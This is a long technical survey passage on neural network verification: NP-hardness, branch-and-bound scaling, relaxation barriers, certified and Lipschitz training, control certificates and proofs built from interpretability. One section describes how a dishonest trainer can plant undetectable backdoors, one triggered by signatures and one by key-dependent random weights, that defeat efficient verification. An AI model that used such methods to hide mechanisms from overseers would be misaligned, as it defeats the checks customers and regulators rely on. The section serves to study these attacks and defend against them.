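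Perhaps, then, the hard networks are freaks that depend on exact weights, so that a little randomness of the kind training always involves would make them easy. Soltanalian's main theorem addresses this idea. It builds on a result by Johan Håstad, who showed that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian encodes a formula with m clauses as a network whose highest output is

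(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment breaks. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 in the other case, and the verifier has to decide whether the output ever exceeds 190. The proof then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and constant, all of which start out between −1 and 1. The combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses, but so does the margin of 10, and the margin stays ahead. The correct answer survives the noise with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

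This technical report needs independent checking, because it has a single author, who discloses that language models helped substantially with exploring the proof and drafting the text. Its scope is also narrow, since training a network is very different from adding noise to a puzzle. Soltanalian states that the report does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and that fast verification may still be possible where training leaves wide margins or few unstable neurons.

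The worst case is even harder for transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether some input makes a transformer give a specified output. They proved the question undecidable for the idealised transformers theorists usually study, which accept inputs of any length. This means that no algorithm can answer it in every case, however long it runs. The question becomes decidable if the transformer computes with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, but they found settings in which it is still provably harder than any NP-complete problem. Real systems also limit the length of their inputs, and the undecidability does not arise in a benchmark where all the pictures are the same size.

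### What a thousand times more compute buys

Suppose a verifier checks a million cases a second, forty times the rate of α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu networks. In a day it checks 86.4 billion cases, enough for a full case tree over 36 unstable neurons, which has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, cases. A thousand times more compute would raise the limit to 46 neurons. A million verifiers running at the original speed for a year would raise it to 64.

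Verifiers never search the full tree, of course, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. A better model lets each further level of splitting multiply the work by some number b, which is 2 for a full tree and smaller when the verifier prunes. Multiplying the compute by R then buys

log R / log b

additional levels. Reluplex provides a rough value for b. If the work in its 110-hour run had grown evenly from level to level, the 37,000 splits per network and the average maximum depth of 47 would put b at about 1.25, and a thousand times more compute would have bought 31 levels instead of ten. With b at 1.01 it would buy almost 700.

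Lowering b therefore helps far more than buying hardware, and supporters of scaling can fairly say that tuned bounds and clipping already lower it. But for any fixed b above 1, a thousandfold increase in compute adds only a fixed number of levels, while developers increase network size by multiples. If doubling a network's width doubles both its unstable neurons and the depth of splits it needs, the compute required will soon exceed what hardware can supply. The scaling view holds only if b moves towards 1 as networks grow, or if the required depth levels off. Either could happen, but faster GPUs would not make either more likely.

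Adding GPUs does solve the separate problem of memory. The National Academies note that large networks with many varying inputs require memory-efficient programs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two ways of dividing a model among several GPUs to verification. With enough GPUs, a verifier can compute bounds for a network that would not fit on one. The number of cases stays the same, however, and according to the paper, a complete verifier's worst-case complexity is exponential.

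### The limits of relaxation

A verifier avoids splits when its bounds are tight, so the scaling view depends on how tight a relaxation can be. Unless P = NP, any method that computes bounds in polynomial time must give loose ones for some networks, because otherwise we could use it to solve every formula through the encoding above. More specific theorems describe where particular relaxations fail.

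Plain intervals are the loosest relaxation and have the strictest limit. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Training cannot remove this limit, because the theorem covers every such network. But the theorem applies only to intervals computed in one pass over the whole input set. Splitting the set into smaller boxes tightens the intervals, and other relaxations keep information that intervals discard.

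The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately but keeps track of the neuron's input. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many verifiers of the time approximated the best possible relaxation that handles neurons one by one. They then computed the bound from that relaxation exactly, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. It was only slightly better than the bounds from the faster approximations, and a wide gap remained between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks had failed to disprove. Better tuning of single-neuron bounds could therefore achieve little more.

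The network z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, has the same gap in miniature. The triangles cannot prove a bound below 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. A constraint that mentions both neurons at once removes the gap. If d₁ and d₂ are their outputs, then

d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0.5

for every x, because the first neuron always receives exactly 0.5 more than the second. This one inequality proves the bound without a split.

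Finding such multi-neuron constraints takes a lot of computation when a network has thousands of neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Ido Shmuel and Guy Katz compute them for only a few neurons, which they select with the same heuristics that verifiers use to choose splits. On small, fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49% more problems than the original and took 17% less time. This shows that the single-neuron barrier limits only one family of relaxation methods.

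There is a further barrier behind it. Consider

w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), with x between −1 and 1.

The network's first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and its second computes w = p − ReLU(p − q). If x is positive, w = x − x = 0, and otherwise both terms are 0. The output w is therefore always 0. A linear relaxation describes a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible values of (p, q), so the set must also contain their midpoint (½, ½), which the network never produces because p or q is always 0. At that midpoint, w = ½ − ReLU(0) = ½. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove an upper bound on w below ½, even if its relaxation of each layer treats all the neurons together and is as tight as possible.

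Relaxing both layers jointly would fix this example, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2025) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that this does not work in general. A relaxation that perfectly captures a fixed number of neurons and layers, however large, is still inexact for some networks. They also proved that the verifier can get exact answers by dividing the input set into suitable pieces. For w, two pieces are enough, one with x positive and one with x negative.

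Supporters of scaling can also cite that second result in reply. Barrier theorems limit what one round of bounds can achieve, and branch and bound exists because one round is often not enough. Huan Zhang, a co-author of Salman and colleagues' paper, went on to help develop β-CROWN, which combines the limited single-neuron bounds with fast splitting. The theorems do rule out a convex relaxation so good that large networks need no splits. Some splitting will still be necessary, and the compute this takes depends on how many pieces a network requires.

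### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The worst-case networks described so far were artificial, and nobody would put one into an aircraft by accident, but someone might do it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier can add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

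One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it switches its answer. A tester who can run both the original and the altered classifier, but has no key, cannot find in any realistic amount of time an input on which they differ. A tester who can also read the parameters may notice the part that checks signatures. But a verifier would have to forge a signature to report a counterexample, and signature schemes are designed to prevent forgery.

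The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees every parameter and all the training data. It works for certain simple models whose first layer consists of random weights that training does not change. The dishonest company draws these weights from a slightly different distribution, for which it holds a secret key. Under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

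The theorem also limits verification. Suppose a customer uses a sound verifier to try to prove local robustness, with a radius large enough to include the changes that trigger the backdoor. Tampered models lack this property, so the verifier never proves it for them. If the verifier were efficient and proved the property for a noticeable share of honest models of the same kind, its verdicts would distinguish honest models from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. An efficient and sound verifier must therefore fail on nearly all the honest models too, even if they are robust.

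Supporters of scaling can answer that the second construction applies to a narrow class of models, and that engineers who verify their own network are not trying to deceive themselves. The theorem also gives no reason to think that ordinary training creates such mechanisms. It matters to customers, regulators and anyone else who receives a finished network from a party they do not trust, because they cannot always count on an efficient check after training to determine whether the network contains such a mechanism. The party that trains the network can choose a kind of network for which proofs are easy and supply the proof with it.

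### A measurement that would decide

None of these theorems establishes how the compute needed for a proof grows with network size for the networks people actually train. Researchers could measure this by fixing the task, the training recipe and the property, training networks of increasing size, and recording what share of the true properties a verifier proves as it is given more compute.

Ladner and colleagues reprint a small version of this experiment by Konstantin Kaulen. He trained six image classifiers, a standard network and a wider one for each of three settings, using a method that makes proofs easier. He then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network.

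| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
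| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first setting, the wider network is more accurate, but the verifier proved fewer of its properties and timed out more than twice as often. If every property that timed out is true, the wide network is robust on about 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. If they are all false, the standard network is robust on more images than the wide one. These runs therefore can't settle which network is safer, and Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for further progress. In the second setting, however, extra width did not affect how often the verifier timed out. Only 5% of the 60,000 tasks across both settings timed out, so most properties of these networks are far from the worst case for verification.

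Two network sizes are too few to show how verification time grows. Suppose a verifier needs 10 seconds to prove half of the true properties of a network with 1,000 neurons, and 100 seconds for a network with 2,000. If the time grows tenfold with each doubling in size, a network with 8,000 neurons needs 10,000 seconds, and more hardware can offset the growth for a long time. If it grows tenfold with every additional 1,000 neurons, the same network needs 100 million seconds, or about three years. Both patterns fit the first two networks, so the experiment needs at least four or five sizes.

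It also needs a wide range of compute budgets, but each year's VNN-COMP results cover only one. Kaulen sorted his tasks into those that took up to 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, and such timings could supply the first part of a curve. The networks are not hard to produce either. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), an early paper on NeuralSAT, uses a generator called GDVB that takes one network and varies the number of layers and neurons per layer.

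The researchers would have to count unstable neurons as well as parameters. They would also have to search hard for counterexamples first, so that they do not mistake false properties for true ones that are hard to prove. With 100 properties per network and a limit of a million seconds each, one network size would take at most 28,000 GPU-hours, which is small compared with training a large language model. If the share of properties proved at each size keeps rising with more compute, and the compute needed grows by a constant factor with each doubling in size, the scaling view is right about trained networks. If the share instead levels off, and does so at a lower level for each larger network, the exponential growth in the theorems also occurs in trained networks.

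## Training and building networks that are easy to verify

Developers who control training can aim for a network whose properties have short proofs, rather than accept whatever network training produces. *Science of Safe AI* calls for making safety a "first-class design objective" in learning algorithms and architectures, and discusses whether it should enter as a constraint, a term in the training loss or a choice of architecture.

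The small network from the first section shows how much the choice of weights can matter. The output of z = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, never exceeds 0.5, but intervals gave a bound of 1.5, triangles gave 0.75, and the proof needed a split. Now take

z = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)).

This network computes the same function. Its inner neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1.5, so the outer neuron receives a value between −1 and 0.5. The outer neuron's output then lies between 0 and 0.5, and so does z. Plain intervals, which take the least compute of any bounds, give the exact answer without any split.

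The hardness theorems imply that no verifier is fast on every network (unless P = NP). This approach is still possible because a developer needs only one network that performs its task and is easy to verify.

### Training on a bound of the worst case

An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s)),

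where s is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the scores sᵢ of all the others. The loss is small when the correct class is far ahead.

Certified training puts a bound on the worst case into this formula. For each training image, the program propagates intervals for all permitted changes to the pixels, and obtains the lowest score the correct class could get and the highest score each rival could get. Call the difference between them mᵢ. The new loss is

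log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

If every mᵢ is positive, the intervals have already proved that the network keeps the correct label for that image.

Suppose there is one rival class, the correct class scores between 2 and 4, and the rival scores between 1 and 3. On the unchanged image the scores are 3 and 2, so the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. The worst-case difference is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.31. If training narrows the intervals to 2.8–3.2 and 1.8–2.2, the scores on the unchanged image stay the same, but the worst-case loss falls to 0.44. The worst-case difference rises to 0.6, and because it is now positive, the network is provably robust on this image.

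Narrow intervals also mean fewer unstable neurons. If a neuron's weighted sum lies within r of a central value c, the neuron is unstable when c is less than r away from zero. The value of r is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by the uncertainty of the corresponding input. Training can reduce r by shrinking the weights, and it can adjust the neuron's constant to keep c where it was. It can also push c so far below zero that the neuron is off for every permitted change and adds no uncertainty. Both changes move neurons away from the bend in the ReLU, where a verifier would have to split. They also reduce accuracy, because a network with small weights and many inactive neurons can represent fewer functions.

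Adversarial training, the older alternative, attacks each training image and trains the network on the most damaging change it finds. An attack may miss the worst change, so this loss is a lower bound on the true worst case, whereas the interval loss is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, letting every pixel value change by up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network classified 73.55% of the unchanged images correctly, and a strong set of attacks failed to change its answer on 41.99%. But α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images.

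They then trained a second network of the same shape with a method called AD-CERT, which adds the interval loss to an adversarial one. The second network learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the first network gives to the unchanged ones. It classified 53.69% of unchanged images correctly and withstood the attacks on 36.69%, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.84%. Verification therefore settled almost every case in which the attacks had failed, as advocates of this approach want, but accuracy on unchanged images was almost 20 percentage points lower than the first network's.

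Most recent methods mix the two losses in some such way:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

The mixture is no longer a valid bound on the worst case, but this does not weaken the guarantee, because the verifier checks the finished network with sound bounds. The weight of the interval loss, α, can be tiny. When Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 towards 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, an image collection with 200 classes, ordinary accuracy rose steadily. The share of images with a proof also rose at first, then collapsed. Another method, SABR, propagates intervals only for a small box around the most damaging change, not for the full range of changes.

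*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) presents CC-Dist, which also learns from an adversarially trained network but copies its internal features instead of its class probabilities. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The last two rows are for SortNet, which does not use ReLUs and has a built-in limit on how fast its output can change. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) obtained the result in the last row by adding artificial images to the training data.

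| Method | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Interval loss, introduced in 2018 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP, a simple mixture of the two losses | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with artificial training images | 54.75% | 41.78% |

The ReLU networks have gained about six points of ordinary accuracy over the plain interval loss, but hardly any provable robustness. The gains are much larger for smaller input changes of up to 2/255, where AD-CERT reaches 79.21% ordinary accuracy and 65.08% provable robustness, against 67.49% and 55.99% for the plain interval loss.

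Such figures are probably too favourable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on separate images, every method they examined did worse.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

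Intervals are the loosest bounds in use, but Melis and colleagues write that training on them consistently gives better results than training on linear relaxations, which are tighter. They cite two explanations.

The first, which they attribute to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, verifiers use a line to bound an unstable neuron's output from below. A common rule sets the line's slope to 1 if the upper limit of the neuron's input is further from zero than the lower limit, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 0.99. The slope is 0, and the lowest output on the line is 0. If a small change to a weight moves the upper limit to 1.01, the slope jumps to 1 and the lowest output on the line drops to −1. Training follows the slope of the loss downhill, and there is no slope to follow at a jump.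 The interval bound for the same neuron changes smoothly, from 0–0.99 to 0–1.01.

The second explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that interval training changes the network until intervals fit it. In both versions of the small network, the true output lies between 0 and 0.5. Intervals give a range from −1 to 1.5 for the first version, which is five times as wide as the true range, and the exact range for the second. Moving towards the second version therefore lowers the loss in interval training. It lowers the loss less in a method with tighter bounds, because those bounds are already closer to the true range for the first version.

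The comparison also depends on tuning. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that uses intervals inside the network and a tighter linear bound for the output, and it can shift gradually towards plain intervals during training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched automatically through many combinations of its settings. For changes of up to 8/255, the best versions ended training on almost pure intervals. For 2/255, the best versions kept more of the tighter bound, and the hybrid's ordinary accuracy was nearly six points above the best published result. Tighter bounds therefore seem to hurt most when the permitted changes are large. This fits both explanations, since larger changes make more neurons unstable, and only unstable neurons need a relaxation.

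### Limiting how fast the output can change

A different kind of network makes bound propagation unnecessary. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖.

Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

If a developer knows L, robustness takes one line to prove. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld. A move of that length closes the gap between two scores fastest when it lowers one and raises the other by the same amount, Ld/√2 each, which reduces the gap by √2 Ld. The label therefore cannot change as long as

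d < M/(√2 L).

For a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, this radius is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.42. Doubling all the scores would not increase the radius, because L would double along with the margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate takes no longer than an ordinary prediction, because the network has to run only once to produce the margin.

Computing L exactly for a given network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an easy upper bound, but it can be very loose. In the first version of the small network, each of the two layers has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, although the output never changes faster than the input. In the second version, every weight is 1 or −1, so the product is 1, which is exact. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos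 and Jin, 2025) states that more accurate ways of controlling L rely on semidefinite programs, a computationally demanding kind of optimisation, over the whole network. It proposes replacing these with small conditions on each layer.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the network so that the product stays tight. The network's main component is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The network also shifts some of its features by one position to combine neighbouring parts of the image, and takes the absolute value of others. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so L is 1 for the whole network. Earlier methods recomputed every orthogonal matrix from other parameters during training, which was slow. *LipNeXt* updates each matrix directly by multiplying it by a slight rotation, which it approximates with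 a few matrix multiplications. It corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. A strict guarantee would also have to allow for any remaining rounding error.

This design let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP.

| Images and Euclidean radius | Parameters | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust |
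|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255, with artificial training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy is now close to that of ordinary networks. The loss of accuracy is still severe on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs and on which good ordinary classifiers get more than 85% right. But accuracy and provable robustness both improve with network size. In a test with 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1, quadrupling the network's width, which multiplies the number of parameters by 16, raised the share of correct answers from 40.5% to 51.7% and the share proved robust from 22.9% to 30.0%. The computation per proof grows only in proportion to the size of the network, because the number of cases to check does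 not multiply.

The guarantee is weaker than a direct comparison of 36/255 with 8/255 suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 allows each to change by only about 0.65/255. To cover all the changes in the AD-CERT experiment, the radius would need to be about 1.74, some 12 times as large.

SortNet limits how much its output can change in terms of the largest change to any pixel, which suits that experiment better. Its lead in the table explains why *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes Lipschitz-based methods as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But SortNet trails AD-CERT at 2/255, with proofs for 56.94% of images against 65.08%, and on TinyImageNet, with 18.18% against 28.19%. It also consists largely of layers in which every neuron connects to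 every neuron in the next layer, and Altstidl and colleagues found that larger versions took too much computation to train.

### Controllers that come with a certificate

Robustness around a single image is a modest property. For a controller, engineers want guarantees about everything that happens after it is switched on. Control theory has long had a method for obtaining such guarantees without simulating the system's future behavior, and neural networks can be used in this method.

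Let F(x) be the state of the system one time step after state x, with the controller in charge. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, much like an energy, with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(F(x)) < V(x) for every other x in the region of interest,

where 0 stands for the target state. If these conditions hold throughout a region of the form V(x) ≤ c, the system can never leave the region, because leaving would require V to rise, and it settles at the target. A barrier function B proves safety instead of stability. It must satisfy

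B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state, B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state, and B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never move to a state where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Both sets of conditions involve only a single time step, but they imply something about all later times.

For most systems, nobody knows how to write V or B by hand, so developers train a second network to represent the function, usually together with the controller. A learner trains both networks, a verifier searches for states that violate a condition, and the learner retrains the networks on any states the verifier finds.

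A system whose state is a single number x illustrates this loop. Suppose the next state is 2x + u, where the controller chooses a command u between −1 and 1 and has to bring x to 0. Without a command, any error doubles at each step. Let V be |x|, and let the verifier search values of x from −2 to 2.

1. The learner starts with u = −0.8x, cut off at −1 and 1. The verifier returns x = 0.5 as a counterexample, because the next state is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and V has risen.
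2. The learner retrains with this state and arrives at u = −1.5x, with the same cut-off. From 0.5 the system now moves to 0.25. The verifier returns x = 1.5, where the command is −1 and the next state is 2.
3. No controller can repair this, because even the strongest command lets the error grow. The learner therefore reduces the region to |x| ≤ 0.9. V now falls at every state in the region except 0, and the verifier proves it.

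ReLUs can express both the absolute value and the cut-off, so V(F(x)) − V(x) is a ReLU network with one input, and an ordinary verifier can handle it. The loop may still fail because the learner never finds a suitable pair of networks or the verifier runs out of time.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a drone benchmark from the 2025 competition, with 275 parameters and six inputs, whose controller and Lyapunov function V were trained together in advance. Its specifications are rings, or sets of states where V lies between two given values. A ring leaves out the target, where V is zero and cannot fall further. A small ReLU network also models the drone's motion. It was trained to imitate a drone that moves in two dimensions, and the proofs apply to this imitation. Another benchmark, cersyve, contains safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has one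 certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, including those for the controller and the system's motion. For every state within given limits, the verifier must show that if the state counts as safe under the certificate, it obeys the constraints and leads only to other states that count as safe.

The networks are so small because their conditions must hold across whole regions of states. If a verifier divides each state variable into ten ranges, it has a million boxes to check for six variables. A drone that moves freely in three dimensions has 12 state variables, so it would need a trillion boxes. Better bounds reduce these numbers, but their growth with each new variable is the main obstacle to larger certificates.

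### Output layers that enforce a rule

Some rules need no search at all, because the last layer of a network can be built to obey them. Suppose the output y is a list of numbers that must satisfy a·y ≤ b, where a is a fixed list and a·y is the sum of the products of matching entries. The final layer replaces y by

y − a × ReLU(a·y − b)/‖a‖².

If y already satisfies the rule, the ReLU is zero and the layer leaves y unchanged. Otherwise the layer moves y by the shortest distance that restores the rule. Multiplying the new output by a gives a·y − ReLU(a·y − b), which is the smaller of a·y and b, so the rule holds for every input. This proof does not depend on the size of the rest of the network.

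A controller might divide power between two motors whose shares must add up to at most 1. If the network outputs 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 0.4 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. The limit b can also depend on the input. For example, a car's permitted acceleration can depend on the distance to the car in front.

When there are several rules, correcting a violation of one may violate another. To avoid this, the layer can start from an output s known to satisfy all the rules and move towards y until it reaches the first limit. This works for any convex set of permitted outputs.

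Some rules that are not convex are also easy to enforce. For example, one rule for the aircraft networks in the first section required "clear of conflict" not to have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A few lines of code can check whether the inputs meet this condition and, if they do, raise the score for "clear of conflict" to slightly above the lowest of the other four. The aircraft would then always get some other advisory in this situation, but not necessarily the right one.

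Such layers can enforce a rule only if a program can work out from the current input which outputs are allowed. They cannot enforce "Report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the picture", because the program would have to recognise pedestrians, which is the task the network was trained for. They also cannot enforce local robustness, because it compares the outputs for different inputs. A separate monitor could make the same corrections after the network has run, but if the layer is present during training, the rest of the network can adapt to it.

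### How much accuracy a proof has to cost

The main objection to certified training is that it lowers accuracy. Developers rarely accept a network that misclassifies almost half of its images so that they can prove something about a third of the images. Defenders of certified training answer that the loss comes from immature training methods and not from a fundamental limit.

Only part of the lost accuracy is due to certified training. An ordinary network classifies well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used for changes of up to 8/255 classified 73.55% correctly. It came with no guarantee, so this first drop comes from training the network to resist attacks. Making the robustness provable lowered accuracy by a further 20 points and reduced the share of images that withstood the attacks by about five points.

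There is good evidence that better methods can recover some of it. On TinyImageNet, with changes of up to 1/255, the plain interval loss gave 26.77% correct and 19.82% proved, while AD-CERT gives 40.06% and 28.19%. Both could not have risen this much if the trade-off between accuracy and provability were fixed. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned several existing methods thoroughly, the new settings beat the published ones in nearly every comparison. More data also helps. Altstidl and colleagues mixed the CIFAR-10 training images with artificial ones from a generator that other researchers had trained only on those training images. With the same number of passes through the data, this raised the provable share of one version of SortNet from 36.50% to 41.78%.

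A short argument also shows that a known, small Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out high accuracy. Suppose there are two classes of images, and images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Let g(x) be half of

(distance from x to the nearest image of the second class) − (distance from x to the nearest image of the first class).

The function g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It is at least r on every image of the first class and at most −r on every image of the second, so its sign classifies every image correctly, and provably does so out to a distance of r. But g depends on every image in both classes, including unseen ones. A network has to approximate g from a limited number of examples, and the argument does not establish how many examples or how large a network that takes.

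The results at 8/255 are less encouraging. Provable robustness for ReLU networks has stayed between 35% and 36% through several generations of methods, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that progress at such larger radii has stalled. SortNet and extra data have raised the figure to almost 42%, so the stall does not prove a fixed limit. But better tuning of the present losses has not been enough for large changes.

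LipNeXt shows that networks with billions of parameters can be certified, though only against very small changes to an image. It avoids attention, the central mechanism of language models, because Hu and colleagues found no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant. Building a large language model in the same way would require either a useful bound on that constant or a replacement for attention.

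## Proving properties from an explanation of how the network works

Developers can only build provability into a network before or during its training. For a network that is already trained, a proof might be shorter if someone first worked out what the network computes. Branch and bound uses every weight but no information about what the weights compute together, so it may have to split into cases at each unstable neuron. In the small network from the first section, one observation about how the two neurons are related made the split unnecessary.

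Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning these explanations into proofs. Such a proof combines a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number b with a theorem that, for any network of a given type, b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The theorem only has to be proved once. Running the program on a particular network then completes the proof, and the number of arithmetic operations it performs serves as the proof's length.

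The program can use an explanation to save operations, but the theorem does not assume that the explanation is correct. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a low b and never to a false guarantee. Finding the explanation may take months, but that effort does not count towards the length of the proof.

The specification also differs from local robustness, which covers only the inputs near a given input. Here b is a lower bound on the fraction of all possible inputs on which the network is correct.

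### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, which differed only in their random starting point, to output the largest number in a list of four integers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no ReLU neurons and about 8,300 parameters. Each was trained on fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. On average, the transformers answer correctly for 99.92% of all lists.

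Such a network gives every possible answer y a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. For a list t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ the score is

s(y) = Σ wᵢ (V[tᵢ, y] + P[i, y]) + D[t₄, y].

V, P and D are tables computed from the network's weights. V holds what each number contributes to each answer, P holds what each position contributes, and D holds a direct contribution from the last number. The attention weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. They are proportional to the exponentials of attention scores, which depend on the number, its position and the last number in the list.

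The researchers inspected these tables and found a simple algorithm, in which the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The attention score rises by about 1.24 from one integer to the next, so each integer gets roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. V mostly copies, in that each number above about 6 most strongly supports itself as the answer. Position hardly matters, and removing its effect on attention left the average accuracy at 99.9%.

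### One proof, step by step

The baseline is brute force, which finds the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million lists. It requires no understanding of how the network works. The first proof that improves on it considers each combination of a largest number m, a last number q and a wrong answer y separately. The network ranks m above y if s(y) − s(m) is negative, and the program bounds this difference in three parts.

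1. The direct part is D[q, y] − D[q, m], which the program reads from the table without any approximation.
2. The position part is a weighted average of P[i, y] − P[i, m] over the four positions. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the program uses the largest term. This approximation loses little because, as the explanation states, position hardly matters. In a network that relied on position, the bound would still be valid but probably useless.
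3. The number part is a weighted average of V[tᵢ, y] − V[tᵢ, m]. It depends on the whole list, so computing it separately for every list would take the program back to brute force.

A fact about fractions solves the problem in the third step. Take the list 20, 5, 40, 12. Suppose that 40 and 12 together contribute F to the top of the weighted average and G to the bottom, that 20 contributes a and g, and that 5 contributes b and h. The number part is then

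(F + a + b)/(G + g + h).

The list 20, 20, 40, 12 gives (F + 2a)/(G + 2g), and the list 5, 5, 40, 12 gives (F + 2b)/(G + 2h). Adding the tops and the bottoms of these two fractions produces exactly twice the top and twice the bottom of the first. A fraction formed in this way always lies between the other two, provided the bottoms are positive. If the bound is negative for both lists with a repeated number, it is therefore negative for the mixed list too. (This leaves out the slight effect of position on attention, for which Gross and colleagues prove a separate theorem about the worst order.)

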